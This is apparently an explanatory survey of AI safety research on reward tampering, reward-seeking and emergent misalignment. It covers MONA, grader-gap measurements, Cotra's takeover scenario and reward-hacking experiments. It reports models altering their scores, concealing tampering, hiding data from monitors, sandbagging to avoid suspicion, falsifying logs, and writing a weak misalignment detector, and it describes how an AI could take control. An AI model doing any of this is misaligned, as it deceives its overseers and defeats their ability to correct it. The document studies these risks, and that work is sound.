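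One of the podcast's hosts suggested training the AI on examples of tampering and telling it that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that people would need some signal, such as a button, to mark the false rewards. The AI could then conclude that its reward is the number the camera records whenever nobody is pressing the button. This explanation is more complicated, and Cohen thought it might be worth studying whether adding enough such complications could make the AI dismiss it from the start.

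The best-known objection is more fundamental. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, which isn't a reply to Cohen, Turner (2022) denies that training with reward will usually produce an AI whose main goal is reward. In the essay's main example, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the calculations that led the robot to do this. Even if the robot later works out what the button does, training has never strengthened a plan to press it. A robot that cares about tidying would also have a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it could change the robot so that it no longer tidies.

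In Cohen's terms, Turner's robot violates the third assumption. Cohen sees little difference between an AI wanting to win at chess and being convinced that its reward comes from winning, but thinks it would need an enormous built-in bias to be so convinced. An AI that has to learn new tasks as it goes must treat some observation as evidence of success, such as a game's score or a user's "perfect", and it can interfere with that observation.

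Turner conceded that training on many different tasks might strengthen thoughts about reward, because reward is what the tasks have in common. Developers now train assistants this way, and OpenAI reports that several leading models, at intermediate stages of training, explicitly reasoned about what the grader would reward without being prompted to. This weakens Turner's objection for current models, but it doesn't show that they would choose reward over finishing a task. Even a model that chose reward would be far from satisfying Cohen's last two assumptions.

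### Tampering in experiments

Cohen doubted that the argument would apply to weaker systems, because people would shut down an AI that acted suspiciously before it could take control. But a weaker assistant could still edit a number that nobody is checking, since that doesn't require taking control.

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and others trained language models in a series of environments that the models could game. The models tampered with their reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about one in 730, and in seven of those 45 they also tried to conceal it. The rate is low, but training can make a rare behaviour common if it earns more reward, as in the false-report example.

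A 2026 study, *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, put loopholes into four training environments without telling the models to use them. In one environment, models could access the field that held their score, and they learned to alter it. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes another environment, in which models graded their own answers and were occasionally audited. When audits were rare, the models learned to claim their answers were right whether or not they were.

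Ordinary performance sometimes stayed the same or improved as the cheating spread, so a developer who watched only accuracy could have missed it. According to the paper's abstract, the tricks had limited transfer to new tasks, although IBM Research presents them as general skills that carry over broadly. The researchers left the score exposed on purpose, so their result shows what can happen in training when a developer makes this mistake, but not how often developers make it.

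Agents have also tried to alter the evidence outside deliberately built experiments. During the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, many agents wrongly believed that an automatic scorer would read the records of their actions. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that at least 20% of the agents studied expressed clear interest in tampering with those records, and that about 7% of the records checked contained small falsifications. The agents earned no reward for this because it happened in a test.

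### Protecting the measurements

The broadband company's simplest fix is to move the dashboard program from the assistant to another team. This costs little and stops the assistant from rewriting the code. But Everitt and colleagues doubt that isolating or encrypting the reward would work indefinitely, because a capable enough agent might find a way around most defences.

The assistant also needs to write repair records, so the company can't lock them. Instead, the company could have its network equipment test each customer's line two days after the fault report and base the reward on the result, so the assistant would gain nothing by recording a repair early.

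A breaker would also look for a way to falsify the line tests. If the assistant had a 10% chance of falsifying the records unnoticed, and an independent 10% chance of doing the same to the line tests, its chance of falsifying both would be 1%. But if both results passed through one database, a single change there could falsify both, and the chance might be 10%. A second measurement helps much less if it relies on the same equipment or the same people as the first.

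Neither measure protects the manager from persuasion. Everitt and colleagues discuss an agent whose reward depends on what its user *would have* wanted if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy. For the broadband assistant, that policy might be to send out engineers and never write to the manager about targets. If the manager would have kept the two-day standard under that policy, the assistant gets no reward for persuading the manager to change it. But the assistant must predict accurately what the manager would have done, and it could ignore a genuine correction that the manager would not have made under the safe policy.

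### Judging each step in advance

All these defences work only if somebody thinks of the right thing to protect. *Myopic optimization with non-myopic approval* (MONA), a training method from Google DeepMind, is meant to work even if nobody can recognise the tampering (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025).

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an early step credit for the rewards that come later. This is how an assistant can learn to spend a week on the dashboard program and collect the benefit afterwards. MONA removes that credit. It scores each step as

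reward now + overseer's approval,

where the approval is the overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later. The overseer makes this judgement without seeing what happens next, and training then adjusts the model using the score for that step alone.

Suppose the broadband assistant could also spend the first week ordering spare parts, which would raise the number of faults fixed on time in each later week to 90.

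| First-week step | Reward that week | Manager's approval | MONA score | Four-week total in ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on as usual | 80 | 0 | 80 | 320 |
| Order spare parts | 70 | 20 | 90 | 340 |
| Rewrite the dashboard program | 70 | 0 | 70 | 355 |

Ordinary training favours rewriting the program. Training on the immediate reward alone would favour carrying on as usual, so the assistant would never invest in anything. MONA favours the spare parts because the manager understands why they would help. The manager only has to see no reason to give the rewrite extra points, and doesn't have to recognise it as tampering.

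Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. In the first two, the model was Gemini 1.5 Flash and each episode had two steps. The third was a small grid world.

| Task | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | Wrote correct but very simple tests that poor programs could pass | Got a lower measured reward but wrote better programs |
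| Rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan | Hid the nationality in the wording and used it to decide | Made decisions that didn't depend on nationality |
| Push one box into a hole while a camera watches | Blocked the camera and pushed in two boxes for extra reward | Pushed in one box |

In the loan data, nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, and after ordinary training it found almost none. But the model had learned to describe the same finances differently depending on nationality. It wrote that a Welsh teacher wanted a small loan relative to her income, and that an otherwise identical English teacher had very little disposable income. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the model's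 performance fell sharply.

Both methods received the same rewards for each step, so the difference came from whether later rewards could strengthen earlier steps. The comparison is therefore convincing, but the tasks were artificial. The researchers had to tell the coding model to act as a bad programmer at first, to leave room for improvement. Only the grid world involved tampering with a sensor.

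They also tested what happens when approval depends on results. A separate, unchanging copy of the model made a loan decision from the rewritten application, and the quality of that decision determined the approval. The rewritten applications again contained the hidden nationality, because wording that influenced the copy now earned approval. The same problem could affect the hindsight ratings that worked well for shopping advice. Showing the grader the outcome makes a flattering answer less rewarding, but it also gives the assistant a reason to influence the outcome that the grader sees.

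### What MONA gives up

An assistant trained with MONA can't learn a good long-term plan by trial and error unless the overseer can see the point of each step. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably have given that move a low score, so MONA would have discouraged it.

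A developer can compromise by letting each step earn credit for the next few rewards. In the grid world, a longer horizon often improved performance when the approval was unreliable, but it made the agent more likely to block the camera. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA is probably unnecessary for current systems and recommend better monitoring first. But they warn that training against a monitor can teach a model to evade it, as the loan experiment showed.

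MONA also doesn't prevent tampering that raises the reward within one step. If the broadband assistant records repairs early, it gets 95 instead of 80 in the same week. In the coding task, the model could still have written a program that simply returned the expected answers. The developer has to choose steps small enough that the overseer can judge them and the assistant can't do serious damage in any one of them.

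### A harmless-looking change

In the remaining failure scenario, the manager approves a step without understanding its purpose. The assistant proposes merging duplicate fault reports on the dashboard. This takes little time, so the company still fixes 78 faults on time that week. The manager expects tidier figures and adds 5 points, bringing the total to 83. Carrying on as usual would have scored 80, so training reinforces the change.

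But many of the duplicates come from customers whose first repair failed. Once the assistant merges their reports, the dashboard shows only the first repair, which the company completed on time. The number rises to 95, and the figures no longer show the customers with a faulty connection.

The manager could ask experts to predict the effect of each proposal. If they are asked what the dashboard will show, they may correctly predict 95, and the manager may then give the proposal a higher approval score without knowing why the number will rise. Farquhar and colleagues describe the same danger in the loan task, where traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden nationality and bet on a high score. To avoid this, the experts would have to predict how many customers will have a working connection, and the manager would have to know to ask them that.

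MONA still removes part of the incentive. The later rise to 95 adds nothing to the score for merging the reports. A harmless version that merges only reports made on the same day would earn the same 83 points if it looked equally useful to the manager, so training would favor neither version. An assistant that already tended to hide failed repairs could therefore choose the harmful version without losing any reward.

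## Can an assistant behave well in training and still have the wrong aim?

The harmless and harmful versions of the dashboard change each earned 83 points, so training could not favour either. Similarly, two aims that lead to the same behaviour on every training task earn the same reward, so we cannot tell from the rewards which one the assistant has learned.

Suppose a clinic trains an assistant to book appointments and rewards it for giving patients a slot with their own doctor. In every training case, the patient's own doctor also has the earliest free slot. The assistant earns full reward, but it may have learned only to pick the earliest slot. When the clinic hires a temporary doctor with an empty diary, the assistant starts sending patients with complicated histories to a doctor who doesn't know them.

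The assistant learned the wrong goal from a correct reward, like the agent that kept collecting keys it couldn't use. Shah and others described this kind of failure in 2022. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) recalls a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. In another case, a program for detecting pneumonia learned to recognise which hospital had taken the X-ray.

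The clinic can fix its problem by adding training cases in which another doctor has the earliest slot. An assistant that chooses slots by time of day then loses reward, and training corrects it. This works whenever the developer can find a case where the two aims lead to different choices and can grade it correctly.

Adding new cases does not work if the assistant aims to do whatever its grader will reward. That assistant books the right doctor in the old cases and in the ones the clinic adds, because all of them are graded.

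### Cotra's story of Alex

Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022) follows such an assistant from training to disaster. A company called Magma trains a model called Alex to do everything a scientist can do at a computer. Cotra argues that an AI takeover is more likely than not if three assumptions hold:

1. Magma and its rivals keep building more powerful models, and don't stop before the models could defeat humanity.
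2. Familiar methods, mainly human feedback on a wide variety of tasks, are enough to produce a model that can do advanced research on its own.
3. Magma works hard on everyday safety but takes only the most obvious precautions against a takeover.

She assumes the first and third to ask what would happen if nobody did anything more, without claiming that they are true. She also thinks the exact scenario is very unlikely, because it has one giant training run and a clean break between the laboratory and the outside world.

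Alex first learns to predict text and video, then to imitate people using computers. Magma then trains it by reinforcement learning on mathematics puzzles, games, programming, business advice and many other tasks, chosen to develop its ability to handle unfamiliar problems and make inventive plans.

Alex also learns how its own training works, because people talk to it and rate it all day, it reads about machine learning, and its job includes writing software to train other models. Cotra compares Alex to a student who knows exactly how a professor's politics affect grades.

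Some of the graders' mistakes are predictable. If the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s, Alex would have earned more reward by hiding any evidence that the Earth goes round the Sun. Magma's graders will have false beliefs of their own. They will also tend to overvalue quick fixes and underrate rare disasters, so Alex can earn more reward by making a supply chain run smoothly from day to day while leaving it exposed to a serious shortage.

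Under these conditions, the best-scoring strategy is to look as good as possible to the graders, even when that conflicts with what they intended. Cotra calls this *playing the training game*. Its advantage over honest work may be tiny. Suppose honest work earns 8 points on each of 1,000 tasks, but a small deception would earn 9 on ten of them. An assistant that is always honest averages 8 points, and one that deceives the graders on those ten tasks averages 8.01. Under exponential weights, with the same learning rate and 1% starting probability as the false report, the deceptive strategy would need about 920 steps to become the more likely one, whereas the false report needed five. If working out what the grader wants lowered the score by even 0.02 points a task, perhaps because training penalised long reasoning, the honest strategy would score higher.

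Cotra considers the obvious remedies, such as more thoughtful graders, instructions not to cheat, and staged temptations with a penalty for giving in. She expects them to remove nearly all the bad behaviour that people can test for. But more thoughtful graders have weaknesses too, and staged temptations give a model a reason to work out which ones are staged. Even if Magma removed every case in which deception earns more reward, honesty would earn only as much as playing the training game.

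In the laboratory, the harm amounts to some flattery and corner-cutting. Then Magma releases hundreds of thousands or even millions of copies of Alex to design chips, robots and better versions of Alex. Research moves so fast that people can no longer follow it, and they grade the copies on crude signs such as rising profits. Eventually the copies can seize the computers that record their rewards, or the people who enter those rewards. They can then expect more reward from taking control than from continuing to please people.

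Alex ends up protecting its reward by force, like Cohen's AI with the camera, but Cotra's argument also covers a model that wants something other than reward. Alex will probably get more of whatever it wants if people can't retrain it. An Alex that wanted to help people would be an exception, but it too would have had to play the training game, so its behaviour in the laboratory could not show that it was different. Cotra also doubts that a conscience would stop Alex from rebelling, because people with ordinary morals might rebel against a group that controlled them completely.

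If Magma caught a premature attempt and gave it a large negative reward, Alex would learn to avoid attempts that people can detect in time to punish. Its next attempt would then come later and be better prepared.

The clinic's assistant failed in a new situation because it misapplied what it had learned. Alex is good at applying what it has learned, so Cotra expects the danger Alex illustrates to grow as models improve.

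### Does reward become the goal?

Alex Turner asked Cotra why a model would come to value reward at all. In his example, a rubbish-collecting robot never aims at the button used to train it. Some neuroscientists know they could stimulate their own brains to produce intense reward, but they don't do it.

Cotra replied that her claim is about behaviour. She argued that once a model can work out what would score best, training will favour doing whatever scores best over always being nice. The model might do this because it wants reward, or because it wants to fill the distant future with paperclips and has to get through training first. Turner asked where this selection would come from, since no developer would throw away an impressive model for missing one reward. Cotra answered that the learning algorithm selects through its many small adjustments.

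This reply answers part of the objection, but it makes the rest of Cotra's account harder to support. If training selects only for behaviour, good scores in the laboratory are weak evidence of what the model will do once nobody can correct it. Cotra has to rely on the separate argument that most aims would favour a takeover, for which selection during training provides no evidence.

Another reader pointed out that some aims hardly ever conflict with reward. A model that avoids hurting people, or avoids actions its graders would later regret, will score well from the start of training. These simple, reliable aims could become a large part of the model's goals, and a takeover would conflict with them. The model might also learn to give less weight to the distant future, as people do.

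Cotra disagreed about how often reward and honesty conflict. She thinks a model could score slightly higher on practically every complex task by thinking about the grader and being a little less than frank. How often that is true probably depends on the work. The clinic's assistant would gain little by deceiving anyone about a booking, but the research assistants that Greenblatt observed could hide a great deal.

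Cotra also described an experiment that could make her more hopeful. Researchers could train a model to pursue red things, then reward it for pursuing blue ones. If the model kept pursuing red things, that would suggest an honest habit formed early might survive later rewards for dishonesty. She expected sceptics of her story to consider the test unfair.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

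Højmark and colleagues found a way to distinguish a model that cares about its grader from one that cares about its user, by changing what the model believed about its grader. For example, they used the choice Python programmers often have between writing a step as a loop or as a more compact "comprehension". They wrote many made-up news articles, papers and textbooks in which graders reward comprehensions and another party, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers loops. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed, then gave both copies the same programming tasks.

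Their measure is the difference between the two copies:

grader gap = rate_f(G_f, D_¬f) − rate_f(G_¬f, D_f)

Here *f* is a feature, such as using comprehensions, and rate_f is how often it appears in the model's work. G_f means that the model believes the grader prefers *f*, and D_¬f means that it believes the other party prefers the opposite. The gap is 100 percentage points for a model that always follows the grader, zero for one that ignores both preferences, and −100 for one that always follows the other party.

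Subtracting one copy's rate from the other's removes a possible false alarm. Reading about comprehensions might make a model use them more, whatever it has learned about graders. If that raised the rate from 50% to 60% in both copies, the gap would still be zero. A model might also assume that users like whatever graders like, so giving users and graders opposite preferences removes a second possible false alarm.

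Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have taken less work, but models can recognise such a statement as a test. When Højmark and colleagues tried it, GPT-5.5 recognised the test and wrote the code the way the user wanted. Another model reasoned that it should side with the user because graders would reward that.

The researchers applied the method to checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, which are copies that OpenAI saved during a training run. The run was meant to make the model more capable and included no safety training. Across 14 programming tests, later checkpoints tended to side with the grader more than earlier ones. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, so the model had not simply become more obedient to everyone.

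In an honesty test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise. In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as having the opposite preference to the grader's.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
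| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

When the models believed the grader rewarded honesty, the late checkpoint kept its promise more often than the early one. A developer who tested honesty in that situation would have chosen the checkpoint whose honesty depended more on its beliefs about the grader. The result was similar in a second test, where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator.

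As a side effect, both sets of documents made the early checkpoint break fewer promises than before, probably because both talked so much about honesty. The late checkpoint stayed near its original rate when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task. The difference between the columns is therefore better evidence than any single figure.

The researchers checked that the gap measures what it should by testing models whose leanings they already knew. They trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, each copy favored the party it had been trained to please. They also tested models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat. The average gap was 86 points for the gpt-oss-120b version, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The gap changed much less for a version of Kimi K2.5, which matched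 Redwood's impression that this model had learned to cheat less thoroughly.

Reading the models' reasoning would have missed some of this behavior. In tests aimed at reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints mentioned graders in their reasoning in 30–32% of runs but did what the grader seemed to reward in 39–42%. The reasoning did sometimes show the behavior clearly. When a late checkpoint was asked for a random odd number, it noticed a stray note about a grader that rewarded even numbers and answered 4.

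The method shows that a belief about the grader affects behaviour, but not whether the model seeks reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. The trend varied in size from test to test, and it comes from one company's training run before safety training, so it doesn't describe the o3 that people used. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the measurement on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks. The effect did not appear, so reinforcement learning evidently doesn't always make a model more responsive to its grader, at least by this measure.

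### Why varied training might favour it

The clinic made the training cases more varied to stop its assistant from learning the wrong goal, but more variety may also encourage reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* models reasoning about the grader and using task-specific skills as competing ways to attempt a task. On a single task, reasoning about the grader can win if it scores better from the start, or if it starts with an equal score and improves faster.

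With many tasks, the outcome also depends on *transfer*, meaning how much practice on one task helps with the others. Suppose each round of practice on a task adds 1 unit to a skill there and *c* units to the same skill on every other task. With *N* tasks, the skill improves on each of them by

1 + *c*(*N* − 1)

units per round. Knowing the quirks of one file format rarely helps elsewhere, so its *c* might be 0.01. Working out what a grader will check helps with most tasks, so its *c* might be 0.2. With one task, each skill gains 1 unit per round. With 101 tasks, the first gains 2 and the second gains 21.

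In the post's simulations, the less often the model reasoned about its grader at first, the more varied the tasks had to be before that habit took over. When the variety needed was plotted against the starting probability on logarithmic scales, the result was close to a straight line.

Several of the model's assumptions are unrealistic. One is that getting better at the task doesn't help an attempt that involves reasoning about the grader. The model also leaves out the extra computation that such reasoning takes, which one reader thought it should include. The same reader noted that arithmetic also transfers well, though it has nothing to do with seeking reward. Varied training should therefore strengthen ordinary general skills too, and reasoning about the grader should become more common only where it adds something to them.

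Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) aims to replace such informal arguments with measurements. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the researchers tested it on several models and training setups. These measurements could help settle whether varied training favours reward-seeking, as *Physics of RL* suggests. If it does, developers can't rely on variety alone, because the cases that rule out narrow mistakes like the clinic's also give the model more practice at studying graders.

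### Would a model that seeks good scores be dangerous?

In Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, Alex Mallen compares reward-seeking models with *schemers*, which behave well in training to serve one ambitious, long-term goal. He uses the term *fitness-seekers* for a wider family of models that aim to do well in training and testing. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes several types, including models that seek a high reward for the whole episode, models that seek credit for the single action they are taking, and models that seek to have developers keep using them.

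Mallen thinks most fitness-seekers would be safer than schemers. They are easy to satisfy, because a developer can give a model a perfect score by typing a number. They also have little reason to help one another. A copy that aims only for its own score would report another copy's misconduct if that earned a reward. It also can't wait years for a good opportunity, because it can only score now, so developers will probably notice it cheating. The main exception is models that aim to stay in use, because they have a reason to hide their own misconduct and that of other copies.

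He nevertheless describes four ways in which fitness-seekers could lead to people losing control.

The first is *Potemkin work*, which looks impressive but has little substance. The overselling that Greenblatt reported is an early form. Mallen expects Potemkin work to damage safety research more than work on making AI more capable, because researchers can test capability with benchmarks but have few such tests for safety plans. AI could therefore become more powerful faster than people learn to manage it, with no sign of the problem in the safety reports.

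Aims can also change after release. A model that wants reward may discover that nobody is scoring it any more, and it's unclear what it would do. If one copy settled on an ambitious long-term goal, it could leave notes in files that other copies read. It would have a reason to recruit them, unlike a copy that only wants its present reward. As an example of an odd trait spreading this way, Mallen mentions a period when the chatbot Grok often called itself Mecha-Hitler on X.

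The third danger is bribery. If the developer can satisfy a model with a small reward, so can a thief, a hostile government or another AI. They may not need to contact the model. If the model predicts that someone else will end up in charge, it may help that party now to improve its chance of a reward later.

Finally, a sufficiently powerful model might take control to secure its score. Mallen shares some of the doubt that such a modest aim would lead to world takeover, but he points out that a model might not trust people to keep giving it high scores, especially during upheaval. He is also unsure whether AIs that powerful would still be fitness-seekers.

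Current models are already capable of Potemkin work, and there is some evidence that they do it. The other three routes depend on future models reflecting on their aims, weighing distant offers or overpowering people. Mallen calls his own analysis speculative.

### Can an imperfect grader teach honesty?

The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes is more pessimistic. In 2025 he argued that almost every kind of reward in use would eventually produce an AI that schemes. He calls these rewards *behaviourist* because they depend on what the AI does and what happens as a result, not on what it is thinking. A grader that gives such rewards can't distinguish an AI that never steals from one that steals only when nobody will find out. No grader catches everything, so training rewards obeying the rules inconsistently, but it always rewards obeying them unless you can get away with breaking them.

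Developers could set traps, such as a fake chance to steal, and punish any AI that takes the bait. Byrnes argues that this may not change what the AI wants, and compares it to a prisoner whom guards have caught and punished after several escape attempts. If the guards died in a riot, the front door was open and a bus was waiting to take everyone to a safe country, nobody would expect the prisoner to stay. The punishments taught him which escapes fail but didn't weaken his desire to leave.

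Rohin Shah replied that AI overseers only have to be good enough that the AI in training can't systematically exploit them. He thought Byrnes was assuming that the misbehaving AI would have perfect abilities while any helpful AI would be full of weaknesses. Developers could begin with a trustworthy person and use each trustworthy assistant to help oversee the next one. Shah said this could go wrong in many ways, but he didn't think Byrnes's objections counted for much against it.

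Byrnes agreed that one of his objections was flawed and rewrote it. He now accepts that AI overseers might stop a model from drifting very far into deceit. But he still thinks a model trained under them would want to break the rules if it were certain of getting away with it.

A model that can recognise its overseers' blind spots can learn to misbehave only there. Suppose breaking a rule gains 1 point if the overseers miss it and loses 10 if they catch it, and they catch 95% of cases. If the model can't tell which cases they will miss, breaking the rule loses an average of 9.45 points, and training discourages it everywhere. But if they miss cases only when the evidence is in a language they read badly, the model can learn to break the rule only in that language. The therapy model did something similar when it encouraged only the 2% of users who could be gamed. Shah's plan therefore needs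 overseers that find such patterns before training reinforces them.

Shah also argued that a devious plan gets no reward unless it succeeds within the period that the reward covers, which is short at present. Byrnes answered that a planner can plan much further ahead than the period its training covered, citing his ten-year-old son, who has a 30-year career plan. He was describing a future AI that learns and plans more like a brain. He thinks the argument would apply to language models only if most of their ability came from reinforcement learning, and in 2025 he didn't believe it did.

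Byrnes hopes to use rewards that also depend on an AI's thoughts. He believes people have rewards of this kind for social behaviour. A reader objected that an AI could also learn to fake what any imperfect reading of its thoughts would show, and Byrnes partly agreed.

### What a good test score can show

Suppose a developer thinks there's a 30% chance that a new model seeks reward. An honest model would pass a certain safety test 98% of the time. A reward-seeking model that expects the test to reward honesty would pass 97% of the time. After a pass, the probability that the model seeks reward is

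(0.30 × 0.97) / (0.30 × 0.97 + 0.70 × 0.98) ≈ 29.8%.

If a model with the right aim and a model with the wrong aim would behave the same way on a test, the developer learns almost nothing from the result about which one it has. Tests that would distinguish them are hard to design when a model can tell that it is being tested. OpenAI reports that such awareness has already influenced the results of tests of models' behaviour.

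A model may also do worse on purpose to avoid suspicion. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic described a Claude Mythos model that gained access to the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

Cotra expected this problem to be worst for the most important question, whether a model would take over if it could. Developers can't safely give a model a real opportunity to take over, and it may recognise a fake one. It could also wait to act until it saw an event that would be too hard for developers to stage, such as Paul Christiano's example of someone finding the factors of an extremely large number. If bad behaviour stops appearing in tests, optimists will conclude that training has worked, while pessimists will suspect that the models have learned to pass the tests.

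Passing a test before release also gives little evidence about aims that change afterwards. Redwood Research criticised Anthropic's first risk report for not discussing how misalignment could spread among copies in use, and found the discussion in a later report reasonable. Mallen would also like Anthropic to test its models more rigorously on tasks where behaving well means getting a lower score. The promise test is one example.

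### Better rewards, honest descriptions and cheap wishes

One of Mallen's proposals is to improve the rewards towards the end of training, especially for important work such as safety research. A model that seeks reward should adapt quickly, because only its belief about what gets rewarded has to change. The late o3 checkpoint went from breaking 87% of its promises to breaking 9% when its beliefs changed. But a model that changes this easily can change back. Better rewards improve its behaviour but not its aim, so the same failure can still happen wherever nobody can grade the work well.

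Developers could also tell the model truthfully how they will score its work, in a part of the prompt that it has learned to trust. They could then give it a new target without further training. Mallen warns against lying in this part of the prompt, because models that learn from their experience would probably find out and stop believing it. But honesty has a drawback when the grader is weak. If the charity tells its research assistant that a grader will spend twenty minutes on the report and won't open the data files, the assistant learns which part of the work it can skip.

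Another approach is to give the model the high scores it aims for. Suppose honest work would earn 7 points and cheating 10. After training, the developer could give all work 10 points unless there were signs of misconduct, so cheating would gain nothing. A model that also aimed to be helpful could then concentrate on that, but one that didn't might stop making an effort. The developer can't do this during training, because the algorithm learns nothing from attempts that all get the same score. The approach also becomes less effective if the developer keeps training the model on its daily work. A model with an ambitious long-term goal would still have that goal after receiving the 10 points.

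A similar offer could reward a model for revealing that its aims are wrong. Many fitness-seekers would have no reason to refuse. But if the developer withdraws every model that confesses and keeps training until one doesn't, that model may have equally bad aims and stay silent because it doesn't believe the offer or wants to stay in use.

Højmark and colleagues recommend checking for reward-seeking throughout training. A developer who saw the grader gap rise from 16 to 78 points could go back to an earlier checkpoint and find which tasks caused the rise. This is more useful than a single test before release, because later safety training might improve the behaviour without changing the aim.

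The audit has to cover the kind of work the assistant will do, because a model may take graders into account when it writes code but not in conversation. If the developer keeps changing the training until the gap disappears, this selects for models that pass the audit, and the final model may seek reward only in situations that the audit leaves out. The audit also detects only one kind of wrong aim. The clinic's first assistant would have a grader gap of about zero, because it books the earliest slot whatever it believes about its grader.

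## Does rewarded cheating make an assistant worse in other ways?

The payroll assistant earned full reward for a line of code that returned £132 for one particular shift. Suppose training has made such tricks a habit, and the care home then asks the assistant to answer messages from staff. A nurse writes that her wages are £42 short. The assistant can see from the records that she is right, but it tells her the payment was correct. Nobody scores the reply, so lying earns it no reward.

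Rewarding a model for cheating on tests could also lead it to lie in a letter. During pretraining, the model learns from text how many kinds of people and fictional machines behave, and those who cheat in that text often lie as well. Rewarding a cheat strengthens whatever led the model to cheat. If that includes a general tendency to act like a dishonest assistant, the model may become dishonest in other ways too.

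Researchers call this kind of spread *emergent misalignment*. Betley and others discovered it in 2025 when they trained models to imitate insecure code. The models went on to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice, as *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts. But those models learned from examples rather than from rewards, which left open whether rewarded cheating would have the same effect.

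### Anthropic's experiment

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic and Redwood Research reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that rewarded cheating could make an assistant worse in other ways. The commentary *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment* quotes and discusses the paper's main results.

The researchers took a pretrained model and told it about some cheats, either in its prompt or through extra training on made-up documents. One cheat ends the program with a success code before any test runs. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training.

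Other misconduct appeared at the same point in training as the model learned to cheat. It reasoned about malicious goals, cooperated with people who had harmful aims, and pretended to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to work on the code for their project, it deliberately wrote a weak tool for detecting its misalignment.

Ordinary training on human feedback fixed only part of the problem. The model behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. The training prompts looked like chat, so the model could earn its reward by changing how it behaved in chat. More varied feedback training worked better.

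Dubiński and colleagues found a similar split in a simpler experiment. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversations. The model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary test questions, but to 22.3% when the prompt asked for the answer in a code-like format. Such prompts could also bring out misbehaviour after training on insecure code followed by 10,000 harmless conversations.

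Anthropic's researchers also tried removing examples of cheating from the training data, which didn't help, and closing the loopholes, which did. When the cheats worked only about half the time, the wider misconduct was roughly half as bad, so a developer can benefit from fixing even some of the tests.

### How general is the effect?

Outsiders couldn't repeat the experiment exactly, because Anthropic's models and training tasks are private. In March 2026, Golechha, Black and Bloom tried a version with open models at the UK's AI Security Institute, described in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Their models learned to cheat in most runs, but showed other misconduct much less consistently. The table shows results from some of the most misaligned runs.

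| Model | How it learned of the cheats | Average over six misalignment tests | Framed a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B | Prompt | 4.0% | 18% |
| Olmo 32B | Prompt | 6.4% | 27% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Prompt | 4.1% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B | Documents | 12.8% | 65% |
| Olmo 32B | Documents | 6.3% | 25% |

In the last column's test, the model works for a trading firm and can gain influence by inventing a violation by a human colleague. This test accounts for most of the misconduct. In the worst run, the other five tests average a misconduct rate of about 2.4%. That model's comparison run, in which the cheats didn't work, also became more misaligned, so cheating may not explain the whole 12.8%.

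Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, found almost no wider misconduct. They trained GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5 on varied coding tasks and let the models discover the cheats. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before cheating, and it replaced the program that runs the test commands with a dummy that always reported success. Both models also cheated more on unfamiliar tasks, including a chess game. But they scored about zero for misalignment on Anthropic's six tests, except for one that Kimi sometimes failed both before and after training.

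Yudelson and Ivanov then tried to make the model more misaligned by telling it that cheating was unsafe and a sign of a broken model, while still rewarding the cheating. The model cheated less for a while and then resumed, and its results on the misalignment tests hardly changed. Both models can become broadly misaligned after imitating bad examples, so they aren't immune. One possible explanation is that varied tasks taught them a collection of tricks instead of a dishonest character. Another is that the documents used in other experiments had already linked cheating with bad AI. The experiment doesn't show which is right.

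Studies that train models on examples of cheating, without reinforcement learning, also give mixed results. *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), by Mia Taylor and others, trained models on conversations in which an assistant games simple tasks, many of them unrelated to computers, according to Yudelson and Ivanov. The models then cheated on more realistic tasks and in more serious ways, but only some became misaligned in other respects.

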